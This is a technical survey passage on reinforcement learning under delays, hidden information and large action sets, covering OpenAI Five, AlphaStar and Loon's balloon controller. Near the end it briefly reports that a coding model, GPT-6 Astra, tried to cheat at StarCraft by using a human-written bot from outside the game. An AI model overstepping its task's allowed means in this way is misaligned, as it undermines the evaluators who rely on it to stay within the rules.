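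All 18 actions are available, but on the robot an action means "move the motors to these positions". How soon the game registers it depends on the joystick's previous position. Javed and colleagues displayed a marker that called for a certain movement and measured the time until the movement registered on the joystick's wires. Most movements took about 165 milliseconds and a few took less than 130, not counting the time a neural network needs to choose an action. Human reaction times are similar.

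The hardware needed several repairs before it could run for long. Plastic gears wore out, screws came loose, and jerky movements wore down the joystick. The team fitted metal gears, smoothed the movements and added a software reflex that stops a motor where it is and cuts its power for a millisecond if the current through it passes a limit. The reflex can override the agent's choice at any moment, and the agent cannot switch it off. It therefore belongs to the environment by Sutton and Barto's convention, although it runs on the robot's own computer.

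The robot then learned Pong, Seaquest, Ms Pacman, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo from scratch, for about five and a half hours per run and at least four runs per game. The runs took about 145 hours in total, and nobody had to intervene. The agent improved in all six games, with similar results from run to run. Each run lasted about 1.2 million frames, while the usual experiment on the emulator lasts 200 million, or 38 days of play at normal speed. The results therefore show that learning works on the robot, but they give little indication of how well the agent could eventually play.

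Javed and colleagues also took policies trained for six hours on one robot and ran them on a second robot with the same parts and design. The policies did worse on the second robot in all six games, especially where exact timing mattered. In Pong, the agent moved the bat in the right direction but kept missing the ball by a small margin. In MDP terms, the two robots have slightly different functions $p$, and training had fitted the policy to one of them.

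In Pong and Kangaroo, the agent kept learning after the switch. Its performance fell at first and then improved over the following hours, whereas an agent that stopped learning at delivery would have kept playing badly. Each game had only two or three of these runs, but they suggest that the policy needed adjusting rather than replacing.

### Ten frames late

The emulator pauses while the agent computes, so a network could take a minute over each move in Pong without the ball moving. When the robot plays, the game keeps running. The joystick responds 0.165 seconds after an image appears, and at 60 frames a second, about ten frames pass in that time ($0.165 \times 60 = 9.9$).

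Suppose the latest image in a simplified Pong shows the bat three units below where it needs to be, and each "up" raises it by one unit. If the agent has sent nothing recently, it should send "up". If it has already sent "up" three times and the image does not yet show the result, a fourth would move the bat too far. The image is the same in both cases but the best action differs, so the image alone cannot be a Markov state.

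The standard repair adds the pending actions to the state. Let the delay be $m$ steps, let $s$ be the last state the agent has seen, and let $a_1, \dots, a_m$ be the actions it has chosen whose results it has not seen, oldest first. When the agent chooses a new action $a$, the enlarged state changes as follows:

$$(s, a_1, a_2, \dots, a_m) \;\to\; (s', a_2, \dots, a_m, a), \qquad s' \sim p(\cdot \mid s, a_1)$$

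The oldest pending action produces the next visible state, the others move up one place, and the new action joins the end of the queue. Nothing older affects what happens next, and the probabilities stay the same over time, so the result is an ordinary MDP. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces the proof to work by Dimitri Bertsekas in 1987 and by Altman and Nain in 1992, and *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) still starts from the same construction. The robot has delays in both seeing and acting, but the two have the same effect, so only their total matters.

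The robot's agent chooses a new action every 67 milliseconds, or every four game frames. A delay of 165 milliseconds is about two and a half decisions, rounded up to three, so the enlarged state consists of the last visible state and three actions. Javed and colleagues give their network something close to this by including in its input a running average of recent actions that gives newer ones more weight.

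An agent that leaves out the pending actions has a further problem while it learns. Anokin, Rishav and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, work it out for a delay of one step. The agent chooses $a_t$ when it has seen only $s_{t-1}$, and the probability of the next state is

$$\Pr(s_{t+1} \mid s_{t-2}, s_{t-1}, a_t) = \sum_{s_t,\, a_{t-1}} p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\; p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\; \pi(a_{t-1} \mid s_{t-2})$$

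The last factor is the agent's policy, which changes as the agent learns. This makes the environment seem to change too, much as it does in self-play, even though the game's rules are fixed. The factor disappears once the state includes $a_{t-1}$.

### What the repair costs

With 18 actions and three pending decisions, each visible state splits into $18^3 = 5{,}832$ enlarged states. If the agent chose an action on every frame, there would be ten pending actions and about $3.6 \times 10^{12}$ enlarged states per visible state. *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (Derman, Dalal and Mannor, 2021) proves that a classical method for solving MDPs can need a number of rounds that grows in proportion to $|S||A|^m$. A neural network doesn't have to store a table, and its input grows by only one action for each step of delay, but it still has to learn which combinations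 matter. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), the larger input can make learning slower and worse.

Derman and colleagues tested delays of up to 25 steps. In a maze, a table of enlarged states outgrew the computer's memory once the delay passed 15 steps. In eight Atari games, adding the pending actions to the state helped with short delays, but at 25 steps this worked no better than ignoring the delay. Their method feeds the pending actions into a model of the environment, predicts the state in which the new action will take effect, and chooses the action for that state. It beat both alternatives in 39 of 42 experiments. For the Atari games, however, it used the emulator to make the predictions, which a robot in front of a real screen could not do.

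Even a perfect solution of the enlarged MDP does not bring back the lost information. Derman and colleagues show this with a system that has two states and, at each step, switches from one to the other with probability $p \geq 0.5$, whatever the agent does. An action that matches the state when it takes effect earns 1, and the other action earns 0. With a delay of $m$ steps, the best possible average reward per step is

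$$\frac{1 + (2p-1)^m}{2}$$

If $p = 1$, the system is fully predictable and the agent earns 1 at every step, however long the delay. With $p = 0.9$, it earns 0.756 at a delay of three steps and 0.554 at ten, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Knowing the pending actions does not help because they do not influence the state. The enlarged state has the Markov property, but the agent still cannot predict what will happen during the delay.

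The construction also assumes that the delay is constant or has a known limit. If observations arrive after random delays, several may come at once or in the wrong order. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) considers this case when the agent also sees only part of the state. An observation that arrives late may then contain information that newer ones lack, so the agent cannot keep only the newest. A standard POMDP can still describe the problem, but the numbers of states and observations grow exponentially.

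### Computing while the game runs

Part of a delay comes from the agent's own computation, which its designers can change. Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent exactly one step to choose. While the environment moves from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ under the current action $a_t$, the agent computes the next action from the same pair:

$$\kappa(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\;\pi(a_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

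Mathematically, this is a one-step delay with one pending action in the state. A designer can match the step length to the time the network needs to process an observation, so that the agent starts on the next one as soon as it finishes. Ramstedt and Pal also show that turn-based games fit this scheme, with one extra bit in the state to record whose turn it is.

SAC performed worse on simulated robots when Ramstedt and Pal didn't pause the environment while it chose an action. Each action took effect one step late, and SAC had to learn this from data even though its designers knew it. Ramstedt and Pal built the delay into the learning rule of a new algorithm, Real-Time Actor-Critic, which learned faster and scored higher than SAC under the same conditions. In four of six tasks, it also beat a SAC agent for which the environment paused. They suspect this is because their method can use one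 network both to choose actions and to estimate values, so the result is not evidence that acting in real time is easier.

Large networks often need much longer than one step. In this case someone has to specify what the environment does when no action is ready. Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, add a default behaviour to the MDP for such moments, for example leaving the joystick alone. They then divide the agent's regret, meaning the reward it loses compared with the best policy acting on every step, into three parts:

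$$\Delta_{\text{realtime}} = \Delta_{\text{learn}} + \Delta_{\text{inaction}} + \Delta_{\text{delay}}$$

The loss from learning exists in any environment. The loss from inaction comes from steps that the agent leaves to the default behavior, and the loss from delay comes from acting on old observations. In a game that runs at 60 frames a second, a network that needs 100 milliseconds per decision acts on one frame in six and leaves the other five to the default, and more training does not reduce the resulting loss.

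More computers let a slow network act on every frame. If a decision takes six frames, six copies of the network can start one frame apart, so that one finishes on every frame. The number of copies needed grows in proportion to the time a decision takes. Riemer and colleagues tested this on Game Boy and Atari games running at normal speed, using one processor core per copy and more than 40 cores for the largest models. In Tetris, networks with a million or more parameters did no better than random play when they had to finish each decision before starting the next. With staggered copies, far larger networks still played usefully.

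Every action is still six frames old when it arrives. The standard fix, adding the pending actions to the agent's input, does not work here because when one copy starts computing, the other copies have not yet chosen those actions. How well agents play despite the delay therefore depends on how predictable the game is. In Krull, which is fairly predictable, agents beat the human reference score even with a substantial delay. Human-level play was very hard to sustain in Boxing, where the opponent moves erratically.

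Anokin and colleagues reduce the delay inside a single network. If each layer takes time $\delta$, an ordinary network with $N$ layers acts on an observation that is $N\delta$ old. They run all the layers at the same time, each on data from a different moment, and add connections that take the newest observation almost straight to the output. The agent can then make a crude response to new information after one $\delta$, while older information passes through every layer. With recent actions also included in the input, agents in many tasks performed almost as well as one that computes instantly, as long as a single layer was fast. *Real-time Reinforcement Learning*, a summary from Mila, the Montreal institute where both methods originated, presents them as complementary because staggered copies remove inaction and the shortcuts reduce delay.

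All these methods take a more or less fixed time to make a decision. A language model that reasons in writing before it acts can take a short or a long time, and it normally learns in settings that wait for it. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model on versions of Frogger and Snake that paused for it, then tested it on versions that did not. Time was measured in tokens, the pieces of text that the model produces one by one. When the game advanced every 50 tokens, the model was usually still reasoning when it needed to act, and it lost at least 97% of the reward it had earned at a slow pace.

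They then trained the model in games that kept running while it reasoned. On the Snake training tasks, at 50 tokens per step, a model trained in games that waited for it scored 0.02. Training in real time raised the score to 0.55. Also inserting each new observation into the model's reasoning as it arrived raised it to 0.60, and then starting with a slow game that gradually sped up raised it to 0.85. A model trained to act immediately, without reasoning, never missed a deadline but scored lower on average, so the gain came partly from learning when longer reasoning was worth the delay. On a Snake task left out of training, the gradual speed-up helped much less at this pace, raising the score from 0.57 to 0.60.

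## Hidden information and very large action sets in Dota 2 and StarCraft II

In Dota 2 and StarCraft II, each side sees only part of the map. In 2019 OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions, and DeepMind's AlphaStar entered the top league of StarCraft II. An Atari agent chooses among 18 joystick actions and can usually choose well using only the last few images, whereas an agent in these two games has thousands of actions or more, and something it saw ten minutes ago may decide the result.

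In Dota 2, two teams of five fight on a map. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities, and collects gold and experience to make it stronger. A team wins by destroying the ancient, a building in the enemy base. In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy all of each other's buildings. In both games, a fog of war hides every area that is not near the player's own units or buildings. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) models two-player StarCraft II as a zero-sum partially observable stochastic game, a Markov game whose players receive observations instead of the state.

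### What OpenAI Five sees and remembers

A Dota 2 game runs at 30 frames a second for about 45 minutes, and OpenAI Five acts on every fourth frame, so an episode has about 20,000 steps, compared with about 150 in a game of Go. At each step the agent receives roughly 16,000 numbers, such as the position and health of up to 189 units. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) explain in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that they used numbers instead of pixels because they wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and because drawing the screen in every training game would have taken many times as much computation.

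The agent's memory is an LSTM, the kind of recurrent network that Bakker tested on the T-shaped maze. It carries 4,096 units of memory from step to step and accounts for 84% of the network's 159 million parameters. Training traces errors back through this memory for only 16 steps at a time, about two seconds of play.

The designers also put some memory into the observation. When an enemy hero disappears into the fog, the agent keeps receiving the hero's last visible values and the time since the hero was last seen. The LSTM therefore doesn't have to learn to store these values, though it still has to infer where the hero may have gone.

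The game advances four frames while the network computes, so each action is based on an observation that is one step old. The input includes the hero's previous action, which is the standard way to handle such a delay. The agent reacts to an event in 217 milliseconds on average, compared with about 250 for a person in a simple visual test.

### Five copies of one policy

Five copies of the network play the five heroes. They have the same weights, but each has its own memory and an input that identifies its hero. Teammates in Dota 2 share their view of the map, so the copies receive almost the same observations.

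A single agent could instead choose for the whole team, but if each hero had 8,000 options, it would have $8{,}000^5$, or about $3.3 \times 10^{19}$, joint actions. Splitting the team into five agents avoids this, but each agent's environment then includes four teammates whose behaviour changes whenever training updates the shared weights.

Even one hero has a large action set. The network picks a primary action, such as moving, attacking or casting a spell, from a list of at most 30. It also picks one of 189 units as a target, one of 81 points on a small grid around a unit, and one of four frames on which to act. The product is

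$$30 \times 4 \times 189 \times 81 = 1{,}837{,}080$$

but many combinations are invalid, and most primary actions ignore some of the choices. In the two games against the world champions, heroes had between 8,000 and 80,000 available actions on average, depending on the hero. A network that makes the four choices separately needs only $30+4+189+81 = 304$ outputs.

Some of these choices turned out to be badly designed. The agent never learned to use the choice of frame, and always acting on the first frame worked better. Teleporting across the map needed a separate target output because it is so rare that, with a shared output, training on ordinary spells would have outweighed the few examples of teleporting.

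### What OpenAI removed or scripted

OpenAI simplified the game and kept several decisions away from the learned policy:

- The agent could play 17 of the 117 heroes, and its opponents had to choose from the same 17.
- The team removed four items that let a player control several units at once, because supporting them would have complicated the action set.
- Fixed scripts bought items, chose which abilities to improve, decided which items a hero kept ready for use, and steered the courier, a unit that carries purchases from the shop.
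- A separate program selected heroes before the game. It used the network's estimates of the chance of winning for all 4,900,896 possible pairs of teams and searched for the best pick against the best replies.

These scripts count as part of the environment, like the reflex on the Atari robot. Training randomly varied the purchases and ability upgrades so that the agent would cope with opponents who chose differently.

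Berner and colleagues think the agent would have played better with control of these decisions. But an agent given control of an action may quickly learn never to use it, and so never find the few situations where it helps. The researchers stopped handing over decisions once the agent was beating the best human teams.

### Rewards for gold, towers and teammates

The real goal is to win, but the agent also receives rewards for events that experienced players consider good or bad. The main ones are:

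| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 | That hero |
| Change in own health, from none to full | 2 | That hero |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | That hero |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per point | That hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | That hero |

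A kill brings a lot of gold and experience, so the designers added a penalty for it to reduce the total reward. They also subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, which keeps the game zero-sum.

Every reward except the one for winning is multiplied by $0.6^{T/10}$ after $T$ minutes of play. The designers introduced this decay because heroes grow so strong that late events would otherwise dominate training. A barracks is worth 6 at the start of the game, more than the 5 for a win, but after 45 minutes the factor is 0.10 and a barracks is worth only 0.6.

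The intermediate rewards matter because the agent discounts later rewards. Berner and colleagues describe the discount rate by its horizon, $H = 0.133/(1-\gamma)$ seconds, where 0.133 seconds is the length of a step. A win 45 minutes away counts for about $3 \times 10^{-7}$ of its value with a horizon of 180 seconds, and 4% with the 840 seconds that OpenAI Five eventually used. Early in the game, the agent therefore learns mostly from gold, health and towers.

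In a smaller experiment, the team rewarded only the final result and set the horizon to one hour. The agent learned much more slowly but eventually beat a hand-written bot consistently. It therefore did not need the extra rewards to reach that modest level, but nobody knows how well it would have played without them at full scale. The extra rewards loosely follow a scheme that provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but Berner and colleagues say the guarantee does not cover their version.

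With five heroes, someone also has to decide who gets credit. OpenAI used a parameter $\tau$, called team spirit, to mix each hero's own reward $\rho_i$ with the team average $\bar\rho$:

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho$$

Suppose one hero earns 1 and its four teammates earn nothing, so the average is 0.2. At $\tau = 0.3$ that hero receives $0.7 + 0.06 = 0.76$ and each teammate receives 0.06. At $\tau = 1$ all five receive 0.2. Setting $\tau = 1$ optimizes the full team objective, but an untrained agent is then also rewarded for its teammates' actions, which makes it hard to learn which of its own actions helped. Lower values worked better early on, and OpenAI raised $\tau$ from 0.3 to 1 during training.

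### Surgery on a trained network

OpenAI Five trained for ten months, from June 2018 to April 2019, and its task kept changing. The team added heroes, items, observations and actions, and Dota 2's publisher, Valve, released new versions of the game. A neural network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so many of these changes would normally mean training from scratch. Instead, the team modified the trained network so that it kept its skill. They called this procedure surgery and performed it more than twenty times.

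Adding an observation is the simplest case. Suppose the first layer multiplies an input $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$, and the designers add new inputs $x_{\text{new}}$. They extend the matrix with zeros:

$$\begin{bmatrix} W & 0 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} x \\ x_{\text{new}} \end{bmatrix} = Wx$$

Because the weights on the new inputs start at zero, the enlarged network plays exactly as the old one did. Further training moves these weights away from zero if the new inputs are useful. When the team doubled the size of the LSTM, starting at zero would have kept all the new units identical, so they used random weights small enough not to harm play.

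Adding new actions was harder. At first a script controlled buyback, which lets a dead hero pay to return to the game at once. When the team gave this decision to the network, it performed worse than the script. All the heroes in self-play then adapted their strategies to the misuse of buyback, and the agent's overall skill fell. The team solved this by letting the network control buyback in a small share of games and gradually raising that share to 100%, more slowly if skill dropped.

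Changes to the rules alone often caused less trouble. After some Valve updates, the old policy played the new version well enough to adapt through ordinary training. But engineers had to change the observation and action sets themselves, because a new item in the game does not give the agent a new action until someone adds one to its list. The tools could not remove inputs, so the network kept some obsolete ones, fixed at constant values.

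The formal model assumes that the observation and action sets are fixed before training begins. For OpenAI Five, they were fixed only between surgeries, so its training was closer to a series of POMDPs, with people transferring the policy from each one to the next.

To measure how much working this way had limited performance, the team trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of everything. Rerun took two months and about a fifth of the computing power used for OpenAI Five, and it beat the final OpenAI Five in over 98% of games. The much-modified network had therefore settled at a lower level than a fresh one could reach. Rerun also had training settings chosen with hindsight, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the modifications. The team could not have trained Rerun at the start, because the final environment did not yet exist. They roughly estimated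 that restarting after every major change would have taken 40 months.

### Choosing a StarCraft action in parts

Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), in *StarCraft II*, released an interface that lets learning programs play the game much as people do, with a screen, a small overview map and point-and-click commands. It has about 300 functions, such as "move" or "select everything in this rectangle", and most of them need arguments. On a screen of 64 by 64 points, a function with one target has 4,096 possible targets. If all 300 functions took one, there would be

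$$300 \times 4{,}096 = 1{,}228{,}800$$

joint actions, each with its own output in the network. An agent that chooses the function first and then the point needs only $300 + 4{,}096 = 4{,}396$ outputs. The saving grows with the number of arguments, since a rectangle has two corners and therefore about 16.8 million pairs of points.

Choosing in turn loses nothing in principle. If an action consists of a function $a^0$ and arguments $a^1, \dots, a^L$, the chain rule of probability gives

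$$\pi(a \mid s) = \prod_{l=0}^{L} \pi\big(a^l \mid a^0, \dots, a^{l-1}, s\big)$$

so a suitable sequence of choices can produce any policy over whole actions. But each choice has to depend on the earlier ones. Suppose the agent should attack at point A half of the time and retreat to point B the other half. If it picks the command and the point independently, it will attack at B a quarter of the time and retreat to A another quarter. The 2017 baseline agents made their choices independently, for simplicity.

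Those agents never won a full game against the easiest built-in opponent. When a win earned 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, the most successful agent learned to lift its buildings out of the enemy's reach until the 30-minute limit produced a tie. When the reward was the game's running score, most agents left their first workers mining and built nothing.

AlphaStar uses a richer set of actions. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues let the agent choose a type of action, any subset of its units, a target, and when it will next observe and act. They count about $10^{26}$ possible actions per step. The 2017 paper's figure for the same game was about $10^8$, because a player who points and clicks has to select units in one action and command them in another. The size of an action set therefore depends on the interface as much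 as on the game.

The agent chooses when to act next, so it sets the length of its own turns. AlphaStar waits 370 milliseconds on average, but it can wait for seconds and may then react late to a surprise. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023), which describes later agents trained on recordings of human games, points out that this delay has to be part of the action. The paper also discounts the final result by the remaining game time rather than the number of decisions, so an agent cannot make a win look closer by acting less often. The agent chooses the function, then the delay, then whether to queue and whether to repeat the command, then up to 64 units one at a time, and finally the target.

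### Hidden state and human examples

AlphaStar also has an LSTM, and its policy depends on everything it has observed and done since the start of the game. During training, the value function, the part of the network that estimates the final result, received the opponent's observations, which are hidden from the policy, as well as the agent's own. The value function only helps to judge which actions worked, so the finished policy can play without it. In a test against fixed opponents, agents trained this way won 82% of games, compared with 22% for agents whose value function received only their own observations. The method requires access to both sides of each training game, which the developers had because they ran the games themselves.

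The formal model suggests that playing StarCraft requires memory, but how much is unclear. Mathieu and colleagues write the game as an MDP, acknowledge in a footnote that it is strictly a POMDP, and report most of their results for networks without memory. One likely reason an agent can manage with less memory is that the interface keeps showing enemy buildings as the player last saw them, so the current observation includes part of the past.

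AlphaStar's main reward is the game's result, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, without discounting. Random play would almost never produce a working strategy over thousands of steps, so the developers used human games, whereas OpenAI had used shaped rewards. The network first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded games, which alone put it above 84% of human players. During reinforcement learning, it received a penalty for diverging from the imitating policy, and in some games it received extra reward for following a human player's build order. In smaller experiments, agents that used human data in all these ways reached a rating of 1,540, while agents without human data reached 149, below the weakest built-in bot. AlphaGo Zero learned without human data, but it had far fewer actions and could search ahead.

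### Camera, action limits and the meaning of "superhuman"

Earlier StarCraft programs could issue tens of thousands of actions a minute or view the whole map at once. A program that gives separate orders to a hundred units every second may need only a simple plan to beat a professional, so its victory is little evidence of strategic skill. Whether a program is superhuman therefore depends on the observations and actions its designers allow.

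An early AlphaStar won all ten games against two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, in December 2018. It was not restricted to a camera view, had looser limits on its actions, and could play only one of the game's three races (factions). TLO was also not playing his usual race. An early version that was restricted to a camera view then lost a game to MaNa.

The version DeepMind tested later in 2019 had to move a camera and could fully see and control only the area in the camera's view. A separate layer of software limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that camera moves counted toward this limit and that one of the agent's actions can count as up to three on the game's own counter. The limit therefore permits up to 792 actions a minute by that counter, while professionals often exceed 500. In practice, AlphaStar's peak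 rates were well below those of its human opponents. The delay between an observation and the resulting action was about 110 milliseconds.

Against a strong built-in StarCraft II bot, a network trained only by imitation won 96% of games without the camera and 87% with it. OpenAI Five receives all visible information at once, while people have to click around the map to find it. Berner and colleagues believe this does not bias the comparison with human players much, but they did not test that. The StarCraft result weakens their claim, although the games differ, since a Dota player usually controls one hero and a StarCraft player controls an army.

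AlphaStar still had some advantages over human players. It received a precise list of units, including details that people have to infer, such as when an enemy can next attack, and it could select any set of units in one action. TLO judged the final conditions fair, though he also co-wrote the paper. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues write that there is "no universally accepted notion of fairness" in matches between humans and computers.

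### A league of opponents

OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against the latest version of itself and 20% against older versions. DeepMind found that even playing against a mixture of all past versions did not produce strong StarCraft agents, and built a league of opponents with different goals.

Three main agents, one for each race, train to beat every other player in the league. Three main exploiters train against the main agents to find their weaknesses. Six league exploiters train to find strategies that no player in the league can beat. The exploiters periodically restart from the policy that imitates people, which keeps them from all converging on the same attack. The league also saves frozen copies of the agents as further opponents, and it contained almost 900 players after 44 days of training.

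About half of a main agent's games are against past players, and the system picks harder ones more often. The chance that agent $A$ meets opponent $B$ is proportional to

$$\big(1 - \Pr[A \text{ beats } B]\big)^p$$

where $p$ controls how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. With $p = 2$, an opponent that $A$ beats half of the time appears 25 times as often as one it beats in 90% of games. An opponent that always loses never appears. A rare strategy that beats the agent therefore gets a lot of attention, whereas an even mixture would nearly ignore it.

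The league contained about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which each player beat the next in at least 70% of games, that included at least one exploiter. Only about 200 cycles consisted entirely of main agents. The main agents had mostly stopped cycling through strategies, although the game clearly allows many such cycles. As with the Go programs, their training only approximates the conditions under which self-play has a guarantee.

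### Results against people

On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in a best-of-three match, with both sides limited to the 17 heroes. Two games are a small sample, so OpenAI opened the program to the public for four days to see whether people could exploit it. It played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4%. That figure includes 3,140 games counted as wins because the human players abandoned them, some before play began. Without those games, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. Only 29 teams won a game. However, four days gave people little time to practise a trick, and researchers found KataGo's worst weakness only by training an adversary to look for it.

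AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts on Battle.net, StarCraft II's official matchmaking service, against people who had agreed to join the experiment. The final version played 30 games with each race, on four maps, and its starting rating came from earlier games by a half-trained version. It reached 6,275 points with its best race and 5,835 with its worst, above 99.8% of ranked players on the European server. The professional player TLO had 6,334 by the same formula, so the result is evidence that AlphaStar played as well as strong professionals, but not that it played better.

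AlphaStar played anonymously, which kept its opponents from preparing for it. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues chose this so that conditions would stay roughly stationary during the test, and they note that the test does not measure how well AlphaStar would do against people who played it repeatedly.

### StarCraft and similar games since 2019

Mathieu and colleagues trained agents entirely on 1.4 million recorded human games, and the agents played the game only during testing. The recordings amount to 30 years of play, but with $10^{26}$ possible actions, they cover almost none of the combinations of situation and action. Several methods that do well on small benchmarks never won a game against the weakest test opponent. Simpler methods estimate how people play and how their games end, then improve on the estimated policy once. Agents trained this way won 90% of games against DeepMind's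 earlier imitation agent.

Other researchers simplify the game. *Two-Bridge* (2026) uses small battles in which each soldier can do nothing, move in one of eight directions, or attack one of the living enemies. With five enemies, each soldier has 14 commands, and the software blocks any that are currently impossible.

The concern about interfaces has since come up in other games. *AI trained on thousands of Counter-Strike 2 matches defeats Elite game bots* (Borja, December 2026) describes an agent for the shooting game Counter-Strike 2 that receives only what a human player could see and has realistic reaction times. The agent learned from thousands of professional matches and beat the game's hardest built-in bots, which is a much easier test than playing professionals.

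Language models now approach StarCraft II by writing programs. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave coding agents a description of the game, its low-level interface and an empty file. The agents wrote controllers, tested them in the game and revised them, and the finished controllers then played without calling any model. Three controllers by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 16, 5 and 12 of 16 games against the strongest built-in opponent, which cheats. These results are not comparable with AlphaStar's ladder rating, because the low-level interface has no camera and the 2017 paper counts using it against people as cheating. The controllers were also specialized to the opponent they were developed against. Those that Astra wrote to beat the strongest built-in opponent that does not cheat won at most one game in six against the cheating one.

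Lane (2026), in *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft*, reports that Astra also looked for help outside the game by trying to use a human-written bot. AlphaStar could not have done this, because none of its $10^{26}$ possible actions affected anything outside the game.

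## Steering a stratospheric balloon

Loon, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, used balloons to bring internet access to places with poor connections. The balloons floated in the stratosphere, about twice as high as a passenger plane flies, often for hundreds of days. They drifted with the wind because they had nothing to push them sideways, so the agent steering a balloon could only make it rise, sink or stay at its altitude. It had these three actions to choose from at each step, compared with about $10^{26}$ for AlphaStar.

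The agent's task, called station-keeping, was to stay within 50 km of a point on the ground. When the wind at one height carried the balloon away, the agent had to find a height where the wind would blow it back. *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* (Bellemare, Candido, Castro and colleagues, 2020) presents a learned controller for this task. Google later released a public simulator of the task together with the controller, as *The Balloon Learning Environment* (Greaves and Castro, 2022) explains.

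### Three actions and one battery

The balloon sinks by pumping in outside air, which makes it heavier and uses a lot of power. It rises by letting air out, which uses almost none. Solar panels supply the power by day. At night the pump shares a battery with the communications equipment, so an agent that pumps too much in the evening may be unable to manoeuvre before dawn. Greaves and Castro mention that learned agents saved energy for the night by descending in the afternoon, which stores potential energy.

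In the simulator, the agent chooses one of three actions every three minutes for two days, so an episode has 960 decisions and $3^{960}$, or about $10^{458}$, possible action sequences. Having only three actions keeps the network's output simple, but planning is still hard because a descent now may determine which winds the balloon can reach many hours later.

### How the agent receives the wind

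The balloon measures the wind only where it is. For other heights the agent has a forecast, which is often wrong, so the task is a POMDP. Loon's engineers handled most of this before the data reached the network. They used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates unknown values from nearby measurements and also gives the uncertainty of each estimate. Here it estimates the error of the forecast. For a balloon at position $(x_0, y_0)$ and time $t_0$, the corrected wind at height $l$ is

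$$\hat W(l) = W_0(x_0, y_0, l, t_0) + G(l)$$

where $W_0$ is the forecast and $G$ is the estimated error, based on the errors measured along the flight so far.

Suppose the forecast wind is 5 metres per second at two heights, and the balloon measures 8 at the first. If forecast errors at the two heights are typically the same size and have a correlation of 0.5, the estimated error at the second height is $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$, and the corrected wind there is 6.5. The uncertainty at the second height falls to $\sqrt{1-0.5^2}$, or 87%, of its earlier value. If errors at another height are unrelated to those at the first, the measurement changes neither the wind estimate there nor its uncertainty. The agent receives the corrected wind and its uncertainty for a fixed set of heights, along with data about the balloon.

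These numbers serve the same purpose as the belief in a POMDP, since they summarize past measurements to describe the present. According to *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the controller is a plain feed-forward network with no memory between steps. Loon's engineers decided in advance to keep forecast errors, whereas OpenAI Five had to learn what to keep in its LSTM.

### Reward and simulated winds

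Loon judged its controllers by the share of time they spent within 50 km of the station. The agent receives a reward for each step inside that circle and, outside it, a reward that falls off exponentially with distance. If the reward only counted time inside the circle, an agent 60 km away would receive the same zero as one 600 km away and would have little to learn from. Another term penalizes power use.

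The reward is the same everywhere inside the circle. Greaves and Castro show a flight in which StationSeeker, Loon's hand-designed controller, steers the balloon towards the centre and the wind then pushes it out of range. The learned controller keeps the balloon near the edge, and it stays in range longer, as the designers wanted. However, *Machine Learning Methods for Planning and Control of Stratospheric Balloons*, which studies a different type of balloon, found that flying around a circular target could earn more reward than flying through it, and that policies which did so performed worse in unfamiliar winds. It proposes a reward that favours the centre as a remedy.

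The controller trained for more than a month in Loon's simulator. It learned with a variant of DQN that estimates the distribution of returns after each action instead of only the average. The simulated winds came from a historical record of global winds, and the researchers added random noise to cover other plausible winds. The public simulator replaces the record with a neural network that generates new, similar forecasts. The simulator then adds noise $b$ to the forecast $W_0$ at every place, height and time to get the true wind, $W = W_0 + b$.

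The balloon drifts with $W$, but the agent receives only $W_0$ and its own measurements. The noise therefore acts as forecast error. Because the noise differs between episodes, a policy that relies entirely on the forecast will often fail.

### A safety layer between policy and pump

Separate software can override the policy. In the public simulator, once the battery falls below 2.5%, this software blocks descent until the charge is back above 5%. Other rules guard against flying too low and dangerous pressure in the envelope. According to the documentation of the Balloon Learning Environment, a balloon can still fail in extreme conditions despite these protections.

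Like the reflex on the Atari robot, this layer belongs to the environment. It also adds one bit to the state, to record whether the block is on. At a charge of 4%, the pump works if the battery is draining from a higher level but not if it is recovering from below 2.5%, so the charge alone does not determine what "descend" will do.

### Test flights over Peru and the Pacific

Loon first flew a learned controller in July 2019, above Peru, while StationSeeker controlled a second balloon nearby. *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) reports that the learned controller kept its balloon consistently closer to the target, but the test compared only two balloons.

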